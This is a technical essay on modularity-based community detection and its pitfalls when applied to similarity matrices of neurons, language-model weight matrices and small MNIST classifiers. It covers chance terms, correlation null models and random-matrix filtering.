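Modularity can also find groups where there are none. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) studies networks in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link. One example has 200 nodes and a 2% chance for each pair, which gives about 400 links. If we divide the nodes into seven equal groups at random, about eight links fall inside each group. But some partition into seven groups typically has about 36 links inside each. Its $Q$ is about 0.49, in the middle of the range that Newman and Girvan considered typical of networks with strong communities.

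The chance term doesn't prevent this because it gives the number of links to expect in a partition chosen independently of the links. A search uses the links to pick the best of a huge number of partitions, some of which enclose far more links than average by luck.

Guimerà and colleagues give a rough formula for the highest $Q$ of a random network with $n$ nodes and an average of $k$ links per node:

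$$Q_{\text{random}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\left(\frac{2}{k}\right)^{2/3}$$

It gives 0.54 for the network of 200 nodes, a little more than the 0.49 above. It gives 0.38 for a random network with as many nodes (34) and links (78) as the karate club, not far below the 0.42 that Louvain reached on the real club. Random networks with more links score lower, but a large one with 20 links per node would still reach about 0.2.

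Guimerà and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should always compare a network's modularity with that of random networks. To do this, researchers shuffle the links while keeping every node's degree, run the same search on many shuffled copies and check whether the real network scores higher. A fixed cutoff such as 0.3 cannot replace this comparison. Good and colleagues showed that the highest possible $Q$ tends toward 1 as a network gains more groups of a similar size, so scores from networks of different sizes are not comparable. Louvain had reached a $Q$ of at least 0.984 on its web network of 118 million nodes, but Good and colleagues point out that this may not make the web especially modular.

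### Describing a network or testing it

Comparing a network with shuffled copies only tests the score of the whole network, not the individual groups. A network with one real group and otherwise random connections could easily score higher than its shuffled copies, even though most of the groups in its best partition would be noise.

In *Modularity maximization considered harmful* (2021), Peixoto calls the method the most widespread way to detect communities and one of the most problematic. The essay comes from a longer paper, *Descriptive vs. inferential community detection* (2021), which distinguishes two kinds of method. Descriptive methods, such as modularity maximization, divide a network according to some notion of what a group is. Inferential methods look for the process that could have produced the network, and can conclude that chance alone could explain it. Peixoto recommends an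 inferential method whenever learning that the network was completely random would change your conclusions. On this view, modularity maximization can find groups that don't exist in one part of a network while merging real ones in another.

Peixoto's alternative is the stochastic block model, which assumes that each node belongs to a group and that the chance of a link between two nodes depends only on their groups. Fitting the model means finding the groups and link probabilities that best explain the observed links. More groups always allow a closer fit, so Peixoto's version also counts the information needed to describe the groups and adds a group only if the better fit outweighs the extra information. On a random network, this usually gives a single group. The model can also find groups whose members link mostly to other groups, which maximizing modularity cannot do because only links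 inside groups raise the score.

Neuroscientists use modularity heavily, and some defend it as a tool for exploration. *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework* (Zamani Esfahlani, Jo and colleagues, 2021) predates Peixoto's critique by a few months but discusses several of the same weaknesses. It treats the resolution limit and the lack of a single best partition as problems that a careful user can manage by varying $\gamma$ and combining many runs. Its main argument for modularity is that users can adapt it to their question. For example, they can replace the usual chance term with a null model that accounts for the distance between brain regions, so that regions aren't grouped merely because they are close together. They can also look for groups of regions whose connections change between two tasks.

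This answers the objection that modularity is too rigid, but not that it finds groups in noise. How much the second objection matters depends on how the groups are used. If a researcher uses them to choose which neurons to ablate, a spurious group leads to a wasted experiment. A researcher who claims that a language model is organized into such groups has to rule out chance first, which a high $Q$ can't do.

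### Many partitions with nearly the same score

Even when the correct partition has the highest modularity, many others can score nearly as high. Good and colleagues showed that in a network of $k$ groups with equal degree sums and few links between them, merging two of the groups lowers $Q$ by at most $2/k^2$, or 0.005 for 20 groups.

Groups can also be merged in many ways. If the groups form a chain, neighboring groups can be either merged or kept separate at each of the $k-1$ connections between them. This gives $2^{k-1}$ partitions, or 524,288 for 20 groups, and networks with more connections between groups allow more. Partitions with several mergers lose more than 0.005 in modularity, but the number of partitions with nearly the best modularity still grows exponentially with the number of groups. Having more groups therefore makes the best partition harder to find, because each wrong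 merger lowers modularity less and more wrong mergers are possible.

Good and colleagues sampled 997 partitions of a ring of 24 cliques. The partitions with high $Q$ combined the cliques in many different ways and formed a broad plateau without a clear peak. This explains how different search methods can all reach a high $Q$ and still return different groups.

Good and colleagues also sampled partitions of the metabolic network of *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. To see where the partitions differed, they kept the nine largest groups of each and merged all the smaller ones into one. This reduced the average distance between partitions by just 0.05%, so nearly all of the disagreement was about the largest groups.

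A single run of Louvain or Leiden returns one of these partitions without showing that others exist. Garcia, Ashourvan and colleagues (2018), in *Applications of community detection techniques to brain graphs*, advise running the search many times and reporting how much the results vary. A co-assignment matrix can also combine the runs by recording, for each pair of nodes, the share of runs that put them in the same group. Grouping the nodes by these shares gives a consensus partition.

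In the five-neuron toy example, repeated runs would put e with a and b about half the time and with c and d the other half. The co-assignment matrix would have values near 0.5 between e and each other neuron, which describes e better than either partition does. The matrix is worth keeping because a consensus partition would still have to put e in one group.

Consensus can even help with the resolution limit. In the ring of 30 cliques, each clique can pair with the neighbor on either side, so neighboring cliques would share a group in about half the runs, while members of the same clique would always stay together. But this works only if the errors differ between runs. Fortunato and Barthélemy describe a network with two cliques of 20 nodes and two of five, in which the partition with the highest $Q$ merges the two small cliques. These can merge in only one way, so all good runs would contain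 the same error, and so would the consensus.

### A consensus of 100 runs on language models

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, applied a consensus of this kind to Llama 2, its chat version and the related model Vicuna, each with about seven billion parameters. They grouped whole weight matrices instead of neurons, such as the matrices in each layer's attention and feedforward blocks. (They call these matrices modules, and the groups communities.) The links came from a chain of estimates:

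1. ChatGPT 3.5 read up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets and chose the skills needed to answer them from a list of 53, such as working memory, planning and empathy.
2. For each dataset, a pruning program removed the weights that seemed to matter least. A matrix counted as important for the dataset if many of its weights survived, with a deduction if pruning changed the model's accuracy.
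3. Combining the two tables gave each matrix a score for each skill. Bhandari and colleagues then turned these scores into links between matrices, just as one builds a co-activation matrix from activations.

They ran Louvain 100 times on the resulting network, built the co-assignment matrix, and applied hierarchical clustering to it, joining the most similar items step by step.

The skill profiles of the groups of matrices showed statistically significant differences in all three models and at every level of pruning. This is weaker evidence of specialization than it sounds, because the links measured how far two matrices shared the same skills, so groups based on them would probably differ in skills anyway.

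Bhandari and colleagues also grouped the skills by the matrices they relied on, and compared these groups with four categories from cognitive science: memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08, which is what unrelated groupings would give. The models therefore don't organize these skills by the four cognitive categories, if they organize them at all.

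The most direct test was fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow set of examples. Bhandari and colleagues matched datasets to each group's skill profile and trained only the matrices in that group. If the group specialized in those skills, this should have worked better than training other matrices. The weights in the group changed more, but accuracy was no better than after training a random set of the same size. Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the models spread their knowledge widely instead of keeping each skill in its own part.

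However, the random sets were not very different from the groups, since each replaced a group's matrices with matrices of the same type from one or two layers away, which may have similar functions. The experiment does not support the idea that these groups are specialized units, but it would also miss a specialization that neighboring layers share.

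## What chance means for a co-activation matrix

Modularity takes its chance term, $k_i k_j/2m$, from the configuration model, which rewires a network's links at random. This makes sense for friendships, which could have formed between different people. The entries of a co-activation matrix are similarities calculated from activations, so they cannot be rearranged freely. Whether the term still describes chance depends on the similarity measure and on how negative entries and the diagonal are handled.

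### How similarities differ from links

Most pairs of people in a social network have no link, but every pair of neurons has some similarity, even if it is only noise. The similarity can be negative, for example when one neuron tends to be inactive on the prompts that activate the other.

Similarities also constrain each other. If neuron a resembles b and b resembles c, then a tends to resemble c. For correlations, which run from −1 to 1, there is an exact lower bound:

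$$r_{ac} \ge r_{ab}\,r_{bc} - \sqrt{(1-r_{ab}^2)(1-r_{bc}^2)}$$

If $r_{ab}$ and $r_{bc}$ are both 0.9, $r_{ac}$ is at least 0.62. If they are both 0.7, the lower bound is just below zero, though $r_{ac}$ will usually be positive.

*Introduction to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) explains why the configuration model is a poor standard of comparison for correlations. If you compute correlations from random data and turn the highest ones into links, the resulting network has many triangles. The configuration model produces few triangles, so by comparison even noise would seem to have structure.

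### Six measures of similarity

Suppose neurons $i$ and $j$ fire on $f_i$ and $f_j$ of $T$ samples, and fire together on $c$ of them. The table applies six common measures to three pairs of neurons, each recorded on 100 prompts.

| Measure | Definition | Each fires on 90, 82 shared | Each fires on 10, 8 shared | Each fires on 1, the same one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | $c$ | 82 | 8 | 1 |
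| Jaccard | $c/(f_i+f_j-c)$ | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Covariance | $c/T - f_i f_j/T^2$ | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Correlation | Covariance divided by both standard deviations | 0.11 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | $\log_2 (cT/f_i f_j)$ | 0.02 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| z-scored count | Standard deviations above the average count after shuffling | 1.1 | 7.7 | 9.9 |

The neurons in the first pair are almost unrelated, since two independent neurons that each fire on 90 prompts would share 81 on average. Raw counts and the Jaccard measure are higher for this pair than for the second, whose neurons share eight times as many prompts as expected by chance. The other four measures correct for how often the neurons fire.

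However, correlation, PMI and the z-score give their highest values to the third pair, which fired together only once. PMI is the most extreme because it has no fixed upper limit and keeps rising as neurons get rarer. Covariance gives such pairs low values because a neuron that rarely fires has little variance. The z-score here compares each pair's co-firing with what we would expect if each neuron's firing were shuffled independently across the prompts, which makes it equal to the correlation times $\sqrt{T-1}$. Multiplying all entries by the same positive number leaves $Q$ unchanged, so the z-score and correlation lead to the same groups.

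Neuron e from the toy example fires on every prompt. Its raw counts are high and its Jaccard similarity to each of the other neurons is 0.5, but its covariance and PMI with them are 0. Its correlation is undefined because its activation never varies. In a real model, always-on neurons vary in strength, and covariance gives the most weight to the neurons that vary most. Lange and colleagues therefore also tested a normalized version, so that a few highly variable units would not dominate the score.

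Four of the six measures already correct for chance, and modularity then corrects for it again. With raw counts, only modularity corrects for chance, and in one case its correction is exact.

### The diagonal

Suppose that exactly $n$ neurons fire on every sample and that we keep the diagonal of the count matrix. On each sample where neuron $i$ fires, it adds $n$ to its degree, counting itself, so $k_i = n f_i$. The degrees add up to $2m = n^2 T$, which gives

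$$\frac{k_i k_j}{2m} = \frac{f_i f_j}{T}$$

This is the number of samples that two independent neurons would share on average.

The toy example meets this condition, because three neurons fire on each of its four prompts. Neurons e and a should share $4 \times 2/4 = 2$ prompts by chance, and they do share 2. The same holds for e and every other neuron, so it makes no difference to $Q$ which group e joins. With the diagonal kept, neurons a to d have degree 6, e has degree 12, and $2m = 36$. Grouping e with a and b gives

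$$Q = \frac{28}{36} - \left(\frac{24}{36}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{12}{36}\right)^2 = \frac{2}{9}$$

and leaving e by itself gives

$$Q = \frac{20}{36} - 3\left(\frac{12}{36}\right)^2 = \frac{2}{9}$$

| Partition | Q, diagonal dropped | Q, diagonal kept |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b, e} and {c, d} | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| {a, b}, {c, d} and {e} | 0 | 2/9 |
| All five together | 0 | 0 |

Without the diagonal, each degree falls to $(n-1) f_i$ and the chance term falls to $(n-1)/n$ of its correct value. In the toy example that is two thirds, so the expected count for e and a drops from 2 to 1.33. Their actual count of 2 is now higher than expected, which looks like a real connection, and maximizing modularity puts e into one of the pairs. Dropping the diagonal has the same effect on the choice of groups as keeping it and setting the resolution parameter $\gamma$ to $(n-1)/n$.

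If thousands of neurons fire on each sample, this fraction is close to 1 and matters little for most neurons. It does matter for a neuron that fires on every sample. That neuron's counts exactly equal the correct chance value, so any reduction in the chance term makes all its links look stronger than chance.

Lange and colleagues, for example, drop the diagonal before they compute $Q$. Zamani Esfahlani and colleagues note the mismatch in brain research, where the null model allows a region to connect to itself but the measured networks usually have no such connections. Keeping the diagonal does not fully solve the problem, because the number of active neurons usually varies between samples. This makes the chance term too high for neurons that both tend to fire on samples with many active neurons.

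### Thresholds and absolute values

Many researchers keep only the strongest similarities and treat them as links. Masuda and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to choose the cutoff, although results often depend on it. A cutoff of 0.5 would remove a correlation of 0.4 that exists only because both neurons are correlated with a third, but it would also remove direct correlations of 0.3 or 0.4.

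A low correlation cutoff keeps links that arise by chance. If 250,000 neurons were independent and we recorded them on 7,000 samples, more than 400,000 of the 31 billion pairs would have a correlation above 0.05, assuming normally distributed activations. Keeping a fixed number of links per neuron adapts the cutoff to each neuron, but gives links even to neurons that are unrelated to all the others.

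Partial correlation addresses the indirect links by measuring how much two neurons still vary together after accounting for the other neurons' activity. The usual calculation inverts the correlation matrix, which is impossible with fewer samples than neurons.

Researchers often set negative values to zero or take their absolute values. In the toy example, neurons a and c never fire together and have a correlation of −1. Taking the absolute value changes this to 1, the same as for a and b, so neurons a to d would form a single group. That may be acceptable if a group should contain neurons that carry the same information, but not if its members should be active together.

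Absolute values make more sense for the gated neurons of models such as Llama 3. Reversing the signs of a gated neuron's second weighted sum and its column in $W_2$ reverses the signs of its activation and its correlations with other neurons, but doesn't change the model's output. The sign of a correlation between two such neurons is therefore partly a matter of convention.

### Modularity with negative links

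Gómez, Jensen and Arenas (2008), in *Analysis of community structure in networks of correlated data*, show that ordinary modularity can fail completely when the matrix has negative entries. For example, suppose three nodes are in state +1, two are in state −1, and the similarity of two nodes is the product of their states. The similarity is then 1 within each group and −1 between the groups. With the diagonal included, each node's degree equals its state, and $2m = 1$. The chance term $k_i k_j/2m$ therefore equals the similarity for every pair, so every partition has a $Q$ of 0.

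Their solution is to treat the positive and negative links as two separate networks. Let $Q^+$ be the ordinary modularity of a partition on the positive links, $Q^-$ its modularity on the negative links with their signs removed, and $W^+$ and $W^-$ the total weights of the two networks. The combined score is

$$Q = \frac{W^+ Q^+ - W^- Q^-}{W^+ + W^-}$$

A good partition has more positive weight inside its groups than chance predicts, and less negative weight. Gómez and colleagues tested this criterion on 97 types of shop in Lyon, with positive links between types that tend to be near each other and negative links between types that avoid each other. The resulting groups matched the chamber of commerce's categories better than those from ordinary modularity, with a normalized mutual information of 0.23 compared with 0.15. Both values are low, but shops in different trades can be neighbors.

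Rubinov and Sporns (2011), in *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks*, object that this gives positive and negative links equal importance. A positive link is direct evidence that two brain regions belong together, while a negative link only indicates that they belong in different groups. In the formula of Gómez and colleagues, adding negative links also reduces the contribution of the positive ones, even if those haven't changed. Rubinov and Sporns prefer

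$$Q^* = Q^+ - \frac{W^-}{W^+ + W^-}\,Q^-$$

which always gives the positive part its full weight. If the two networks have equal total weight, the positive part counts twice as much as the negative part.

Both versions use the ordinary chance term once for positive links and once for negative links. Masuda and colleagues point out that both versions still assume that links are independent and that one could shuffle the positive links without affecting the negative ones, but neither assumption is true of correlations.

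### What the chance term means for correlations

MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, worked out what ordinary modularity compares correlations with. They studied stock returns, but the algebra also applies to neurons. First standardize each signal $x_i$ to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let $X$ be the sum of all the signals. A row of the correlation matrix, including the diagonal, then adds up to

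$$k_i = \sum_j \text{Cov}(x_i, x_j) = \text{Cov}(x_i, X)$$

The rows together add up to $2m = \text{Var}(X)$. The chance term is therefore

$$\frac{k_i k_j}{2m} = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_i, X)\,\text{Cov}(x_j, X)}{\text{Var}(X)} = \text{Corr}(x_i, X)\cdot\text{Corr}(x_j, X)$$

The chance term is the correlation two signals would have if they were related only through the total, whereas two independent signals have an expected correlation of 0.

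The chance term works against large groups because they make up much of the total. MacMahon and Garlaschelli consider 1,000 signals in eight groups of 4 to 502 members, with a correlation of 1 within each group and 0 between groups. The chance term is about 0.75 for two signals in the largest group and almost 0 for two in the smallest. They conclude that the largest group is the hardest to detect. The correct partition still has the highest $Q$ in this noiseless example, since the chance term is below 1 within every group and above 0 between groups. But correlations within the largest group exceed chance by only about 0.25 per pair, so noise can obscure that group more easily.

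They also applied ordinary modularity to the daily returns of 445 American stocks over 2,500 trading days, and Louvain put all of them into one group. This result is hard to reconcile with the formula. If we subtract from each signal the part predicted by the sum of all signals, the remainders have covariances of exactly $C_{ij} - k_i k_j/2m$, where $C_{ij}$ is the correlation. Each group's contribution to $Q$ is then proportional to the variance of the sum of its remainders, which cannot be negative. Every partition therefore scores at least 0, the score of a single group, as long as the diagonal is kept. The single group may be due more to how the search was run than to the objective.

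### Removing noise and the common mode

MacMahon and Garlaschelli replace the chance term with one from random matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues of large random matrices. A correlation matrix is a sum of patterns, one for each eigenvector. The eigenvector gives each signal's weight in the pattern, and the eigenvalue measures how much of the total variation the pattern accounts for.

Even independent signals have small nonzero correlations in a finite sample. For $N$ independent signals and $T$ samples, with both numbers large, random matrix theory predicts that the eigenvalues lie between

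$$\lambda_- = \left(1 - \sqrt{N/T}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_+ = \left(1 + \sqrt{N/T}\right)^2$$

For the 445 stocks, this noise band runs from 0.33 to 2.02. The largest actual eigenvalue is about 175, and all the entries of its eigenvector are positive. This is the common mode, in which the whole market rises and falls together. A few other eigenvalues also lie above the band.

The method splits the correlation matrix into three parts: noise (all patterns with eigenvalues up to $\lambda_+$), the common mode, and the remaining patterns, $C^{\text{group}}$. It then looks for the partition that maximizes

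$$Q = \frac{1}{\text{Var}(X)} \sum_{i,j \text{ in the same group}} C^{\text{group}}_{ij}$$

This objective doesn't use degrees, so the diagonal only adds a constant and cannot affect the groups. In the best partition, the remaining correlations between any two groups add up to zero or less, since otherwise merging them would raise $Q$. MacMahon and Garlaschelli consider changing $\gamma$ unjustified for correlations, so they find smaller groups by repeating the procedure inside each group.

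With the new objective, the 445 stocks formed five groups, and sectors such as energy, finance and information technology largely stayed together. On artificial data with eight known groups, the method recovered them perfectly or almost perfectly, even when the noise and common signal were stronger than the group signals. Masuda and colleagues describe how the method was later applied to gene expression in single neurons of the mouse's biological clock. Thresholding and ordinary modularity did not separate the neurons into opposing groups, but the new method found an inner and an outer population.

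The common mode is variation that nearly all neurons share, which might come from differences in prompt length, for example. It differs from an always-on neuron, whose constant activation disappears when we standardize the signals. Not all data have a common mode. *Null Models for Community Detection in Spatially-Embedded, Temporal Networks* (2014) applied the method to dengue fever cases, found no pattern that could serve as one, and removed only the noise.

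The noise band also needs adjusting when there is a common mode. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to $N$, so a large one leaves less for the rest. Masuda and colleagues give the corrected upper edge as $(1 - \lambda_{\max}/N)\,\lambda_+$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. For the stocks, this lowers the edge from 2.02 to 1.23, so weaker patterns count as structure.

A partition found this way still needs a significance test. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) compared the maximum score with scores from randomized correlation matrices. The score was not significant in any of five data sets when noise and the common mode were removed.

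### More neurons than samples

MacMahon and Garlaschelli require more samples than signals. Studies of language models can easily have the opposite. With 250,000 neurons and 7,000 samples, $\sqrt{N/T}$ is 5.98 and the upper edge is

$$\lambda_+ = (1 + 5.98)^2 \approx 49$$

The formula for the edge still holds in this range, but at least 243,000 of the matrix's eigenvalues are exactly zero, because 7,000 samples cannot produce more than 7,000 separate patterns. Even if all the neurons were independent, the other eigenvalues would lie between about 25 and 49, so an eigenvalue of 40, which would be striking for the stocks, is no evidence of a group here.

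Groups of fewer than 49 neurons can still stand out, because noise also raises the eigenvalue of a real group. According to a standard result in random matrix theory, a group's eigenvalue rises above the noise band if it would exceed $1 + \sqrt{N/T}$, or about 7, with unlimited samples. For $n$ neurons that all have a correlation of $r$ with each other, the unlimited-sample eigenvalue is $1 + (n-1)r$. A group would therefore need about seven neurons if they were identical, or about 61 if their correlation were 0.1. Smaller or more weakly correlated groups would be lost in the noise, and a different search algorithm could not recover them from the same filtered matrix.

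These figures assume well-behaved activations and independent samples. Neurons that fire rarely but strongly, or many near-identical prompts, could push noise eigenvalues above the edge. It is safer to shuffle each neuron's activations across the samples and compute the eigenvalues again, which MacMahon and Garlaschelli recommend for small groups of signals. Shuffling keeps each neuron's own distribution of activations and removes its relationship to the others. But it treats near-identical prompts as independent, so one should remove them first.

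### Stable groups in a binary code

In *ISBC*, Iacus and Qi (2026) built a network from co-activation. They trained a small neural network to summarize each of 127,600 news items as 16 bits, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) as input. The training aimed for six active bits per item and for all bits to be active equally often. Each bit was active on 34% to 40% of the items, so no always-on or very rare bits distorted the similarities.

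Iacus and Qi linked the 43 pairs of bits with positive PMI, left out the 77 negative pairs, and ran Leiden with ordinary modularity. This gave groups of five, six and five bits, with a $Q$ of 0.46. They repeated the search with 20 random seeds at each of six resolutions from 0.5 to 2. At each resolution, all 20 seeds gave the same groups. The search found the same three groups at 0.75, 1 and 1.25, two groups at 0.5, and four at 1.5 and 2.

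This shows that the search is reliable on this 16-node network, but not that the groups are stronger than chance would produce. If an item can have only about six active bits, one bit being active makes the others less likely to be. If every item had exactly six active bits and there were no other structure, the expected correlation between any two bits would be −1/15, or about −0.067. The actual average was −0.048. Iacus and Qi acknowledge that negative correlations therefore need not reflect opposite meanings. Testing individual pairs would require comparing them with random codes that preserve both the number of active bits per item and the frequency of each bit, which Iacus and Qi did not do.

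They also retrained the network without the objective term that makes the bits preserve information about the texts. The average $Q$ rose from 0.49 to 0.61, but the bits became more repetitive and predicted the news categories less accurately.

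## Grouping units in small digit classifiers

Iacus and Qi built their network from a single similarity measure, PMI, so we can't tell from their results whether another measure would have grouped the bits differently. Lange and colleagues had examined this question in 2022 by applying eight measures to one set of neural networks that recognized handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units and about 55,000 parameters, which is tiny by present standards but made hundreds of repetitions practical.

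### 270 networks

The networks differed in their regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. Lange and colleagues varied three kinds:

- An L2 penalty adds the squares of all weights to the quantity that training tries to reduce. They tried nine strengths.
- An L1 penalty adds the absolute values of the weights instead, which pushes many weights to zero. They tried seven strengths.
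- Dropout switches off each hidden unit at random, with a fixed probability, on every training step. They tried 14 probabilities from 5% to 70%.

Lange and colleagues trained nine networks at each of these 30 settings, for a total of 270. They discarded 21 networks that recognized fewer than 80% of the test images, all of which had extreme regularization, and kept 249. They also analyzed 500 untrained networks with random weights to see how much structure comes from the architecture and the images alone.

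### Four measures, each in two versions

Two of the measures depend on how the input affects the units. The first is the absolute covariance of two units' activations over $K$ test images:

$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k} \left(h_i(x_k)-\bar h_i\right)\left(h_j(x_k)-\bar h_j\right)\right|$$

Input sensitivity compares which pixels the two units respond to. The gradient $\nabla_x h_i$ lists how much unit $i$ would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and the measure multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up the products:

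$$S^{\text{in}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k} \nabla_x h_i(x_k) \cdot \nabla_x h_j(x_k)\right|$$

The other two measures depend on what the units do to the output. Output sensitivity works like input sensitivity, but uses the effect of each unit on the network's ten output scores $y$, one for each digit:

$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k} \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\right|$$

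The last measure uses the loss $L$, which is high when the network gives the correct digit a low probability. Its second derivatives (together called the Hessian) give the extent to which one unit's effect on the loss depends on the activation of the other:

$$S^{\text{hess}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k} \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\, \partial h_j}\right|$$

Each measure also has a normalized version, $S_{ij}/\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}}$, which runs from 0 to 1. For covariance, this is the absolute value of the correlation.

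A made-up layer of four units shows how the measures can give different results. In this layer, units connected to the same pixels have the same input weights, and each unit affects only one output score.

| Unit | Pixels it responds to | Digit it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top half | 3 |
| 2 | Top half | 8 |
| 3 | Bottom half | 3 |
| 4 | Bottom half | 8 |

Input sensitivity links unit 1 to unit 2, and unit 3 to unit 4. Output sensitivity links unit 1 to unit 3, and unit 2 to unit 4. Covariance could link all four, because the top and bottom of a handwritten digit vary together.

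### The search

For each layer and measure, Lange and colleagues looked for the partition with the highest $Q$. They began with Newman's eigenvector method and then improved the result with a Monte Carlo search. Each step of the search picks a random unit and calculates $Q$ for every group the unit could join, including a new one. It then assigns the unit to one of these groups at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$.

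The temperature $\tau$ controls how often the search accepts a worse group. Lange and colleagues adjusted it at every step to keep the search nearly greedy. With only two options, the search would take the better one about 97% of the time. An occasional bad move lets it leave a partition that no single move can improve, and the method returns the best partition it found. The random moves often improved on the eigenvector method's result, and 1,000 random moves starting from a single group never beat the two methods combined.

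The search rarely found more than six groups in a layer of 64 units. It found about as many in untrained networks, so Lange and colleagues suspect that the number depends more on MNIST than on training.

### Four failed predictions

Lange and colleagues wrote down four predictions before the experiments, and all of them turned out to be wrong to some degree.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Dropout lowers $Q$, because it spreads functions over many units | Dropout raised $Q$ more than either penalty |
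| An L2 penalty hardly affects $Q$, because it doesn't favor single units over mixtures of units | It raised $Q$ |
| An L1 penalty raises $Q$, because it removes links between subnetworks | The effect was weak and similar to that of L2 |
| All the similarity measures give broadly consistent results | Both the trends and the groups differed |

L1 and L2 may have had similar effects because both left a similar share of weights close to zero. $Q$ can rise because a layer splits into more groups or because the contrast between the groups becomes sharper. Dropout raised $Q$ but barely changed the number of groups, so the contrast must have increased. Lange and colleagues conclude that the units within each group had become near-copies of each other. This could help the network cope with dropout, because if training switches off one unit, a copy can still pass on the same information.

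They later repeated the experiment with wider and deeper networks. In networks with 256 units per layer, dropout still raised $Q$, but its advantage over the penalties was much smaller. In networks with five hidden layers of 64 units, its advantage on the input-side measures was larger than in the original experiment, mainly because of the early layers. The size of the effect depends heavily on the architecture, so we can't infer from these experiments how strong it would be in a language model.

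### Why a high score is not a useful module

Imagine a layer of 64 units that consists of four unrelated signals, each copied 16 times. The similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between groups, so

$$Q = 1 - 4 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 = 0.75$$

This is the highest possible score for four equal groups. Yet the layer computes only four different numbers, and a single unit could do everything its group does.

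In engineering, the parts of a module usually do different things toward a common result, so their activations need not be very similar. If the average similarity were 0.2 within the groups and 0.05 between them, $Q$ would be only 0.31. Maximizing $Q$ therefore favors groups of redundant units over groups whose units do different jobs. Lange and colleagues accept this and write that the effect of dropout has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module.

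Groups of copies can still be worth finding, because one explanation may cover all the members. But they make ablation harder to interpret, because switching off one copy may change nothing even if the signal is essential. A change in training that raises a network's $Q$ doesn't by itself make the network easier to take apart.

Lange and colleagues also doubt the chance term, because they consider it far from obvious that a null model for random links applies to similarities between units. The algebra of correlation matrices supports this doubt. They leave open how much similarity would count as surprising. Comparing trained networks with their untrained ones avoids part of this problem. If both have the same $Q$, training has not made the layer more modular, whatever the value of $Q$.

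### Input-side and output-side groups

Lange and colleagues compared how all eight measures partitioned the units within the same layer of the same network, using a score that is near 0 for unrelated partitions and near 1 if one partition largely predicts the other. The main result is that the input-side measures mostly agreed with each other, as did the output-side measures, but input-side groups had little in common with output-side groups. Normalization made little difference on average.

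An anonymous reviewer pointed out another possible explanation. Since many partitions can have nearly the same $Q$, two measures might contain the same structure and still produce different groups. Lange and colleagues therefore tested how well the groups found with one measure score on the other. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the best partitions for similarity matrices $A$ and $B$, they calculated

$$\frac{Q(A, P_B) + Q(B, P_A)}{2}$$

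In the four-unit layer, each measure gives its own partition a $Q$ of 0.5 and the other's −0.5, so the measures really do disagree. In the real networks, the transfer test broadly confirmed the divide between the input side and the output side. If those networks had merely had many equally good partitions, the groups would have scored well on both measures.

Training did not create this divide. Much of the agreement among the output-side measures was already present in untrained networks, while agreement among the input-side measures appeared only with training. Training also brought the two sides slightly closer. The divide persisted in the wider and deeper networks, but Lange and colleagues think it could shrink in larger models and on more structured tasks. They also note that recognizing MNIST digits may have no meaningful modular solution.

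*ADAG* (2026) combines both sides to group the units in attribution graphs, which map how units influence each other and the output on particular prompts. It calculates one similarity matrix from what influences each unit and another from what the unit influences, averages them over many contexts, and applies spectral clustering, a method based on eigenvectors. This works best when the two sides agree. In the layer of four units, averaging would give four equally strong links arranged in a ring, with no reason to prefer either pairing. Input-side measures are better for finding out what triggers a group, and output-side measures are better for predicting the effect of an ablation.

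### Measuring information instead

A broader objection is that graph modularity is the wrong notion of functional modularity, whichever similarity measure one uses. A functional module should do most of its work internally and exchange little information with the rest of the network. Weights are an unreliable guide to this, since a unit that never fires can have large weights. It seems more natural to use mutual information, the number of bits that the state of one part, $B$, reveals about the state of another part, $C$:

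$$I(B;C) = \sum_{b,c} p(b,c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(b,c)}{p(b)\,p(c)}$$

If $B$ fires on half of the inputs and $C$ always copies it, they share 1 bit. If $B$ instead fires on nine inputs out of ten, they share only 0.47 bits, because the state of $B$ is easier to guess.

Two parts of a network, $B$ and $C$, can share information without exchanging any. For example, if one counts the umbrellas in a photo and the other counts the puddles, they share information because both counts tend to be higher when it rains. Subtracting the information that both parts share with the photo would leave nothing, even if $C$ depended entirely on a result computed by $B$, because every activation in an ordinary feedforward network is a fixed function of the input.

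The proposed solution is to intervene. We run the network on one input, replace the activation of $B$ with its value from another input, and record how $C$ responds. Repeating this many times gives

$$I_{\text{do}}(B \to C) = \sum_{b,c} p(b)\,p(c \mid \text{do}(B=b))\,\log_2 \frac{p(c \mid \text{do}(B=b))}{p(c)}$$

where $\text{do}(B=b)$ means that we set $B$ to $b$ ourselves, and $p(c)$ is the distribution of $C$ over all the interventions. The umbrella and puddle counters now score 0, while a unit that copies another still scores 1 bit. The best division into modules would be the one with the least information passing between the parts, compared with other divisions of the same network.

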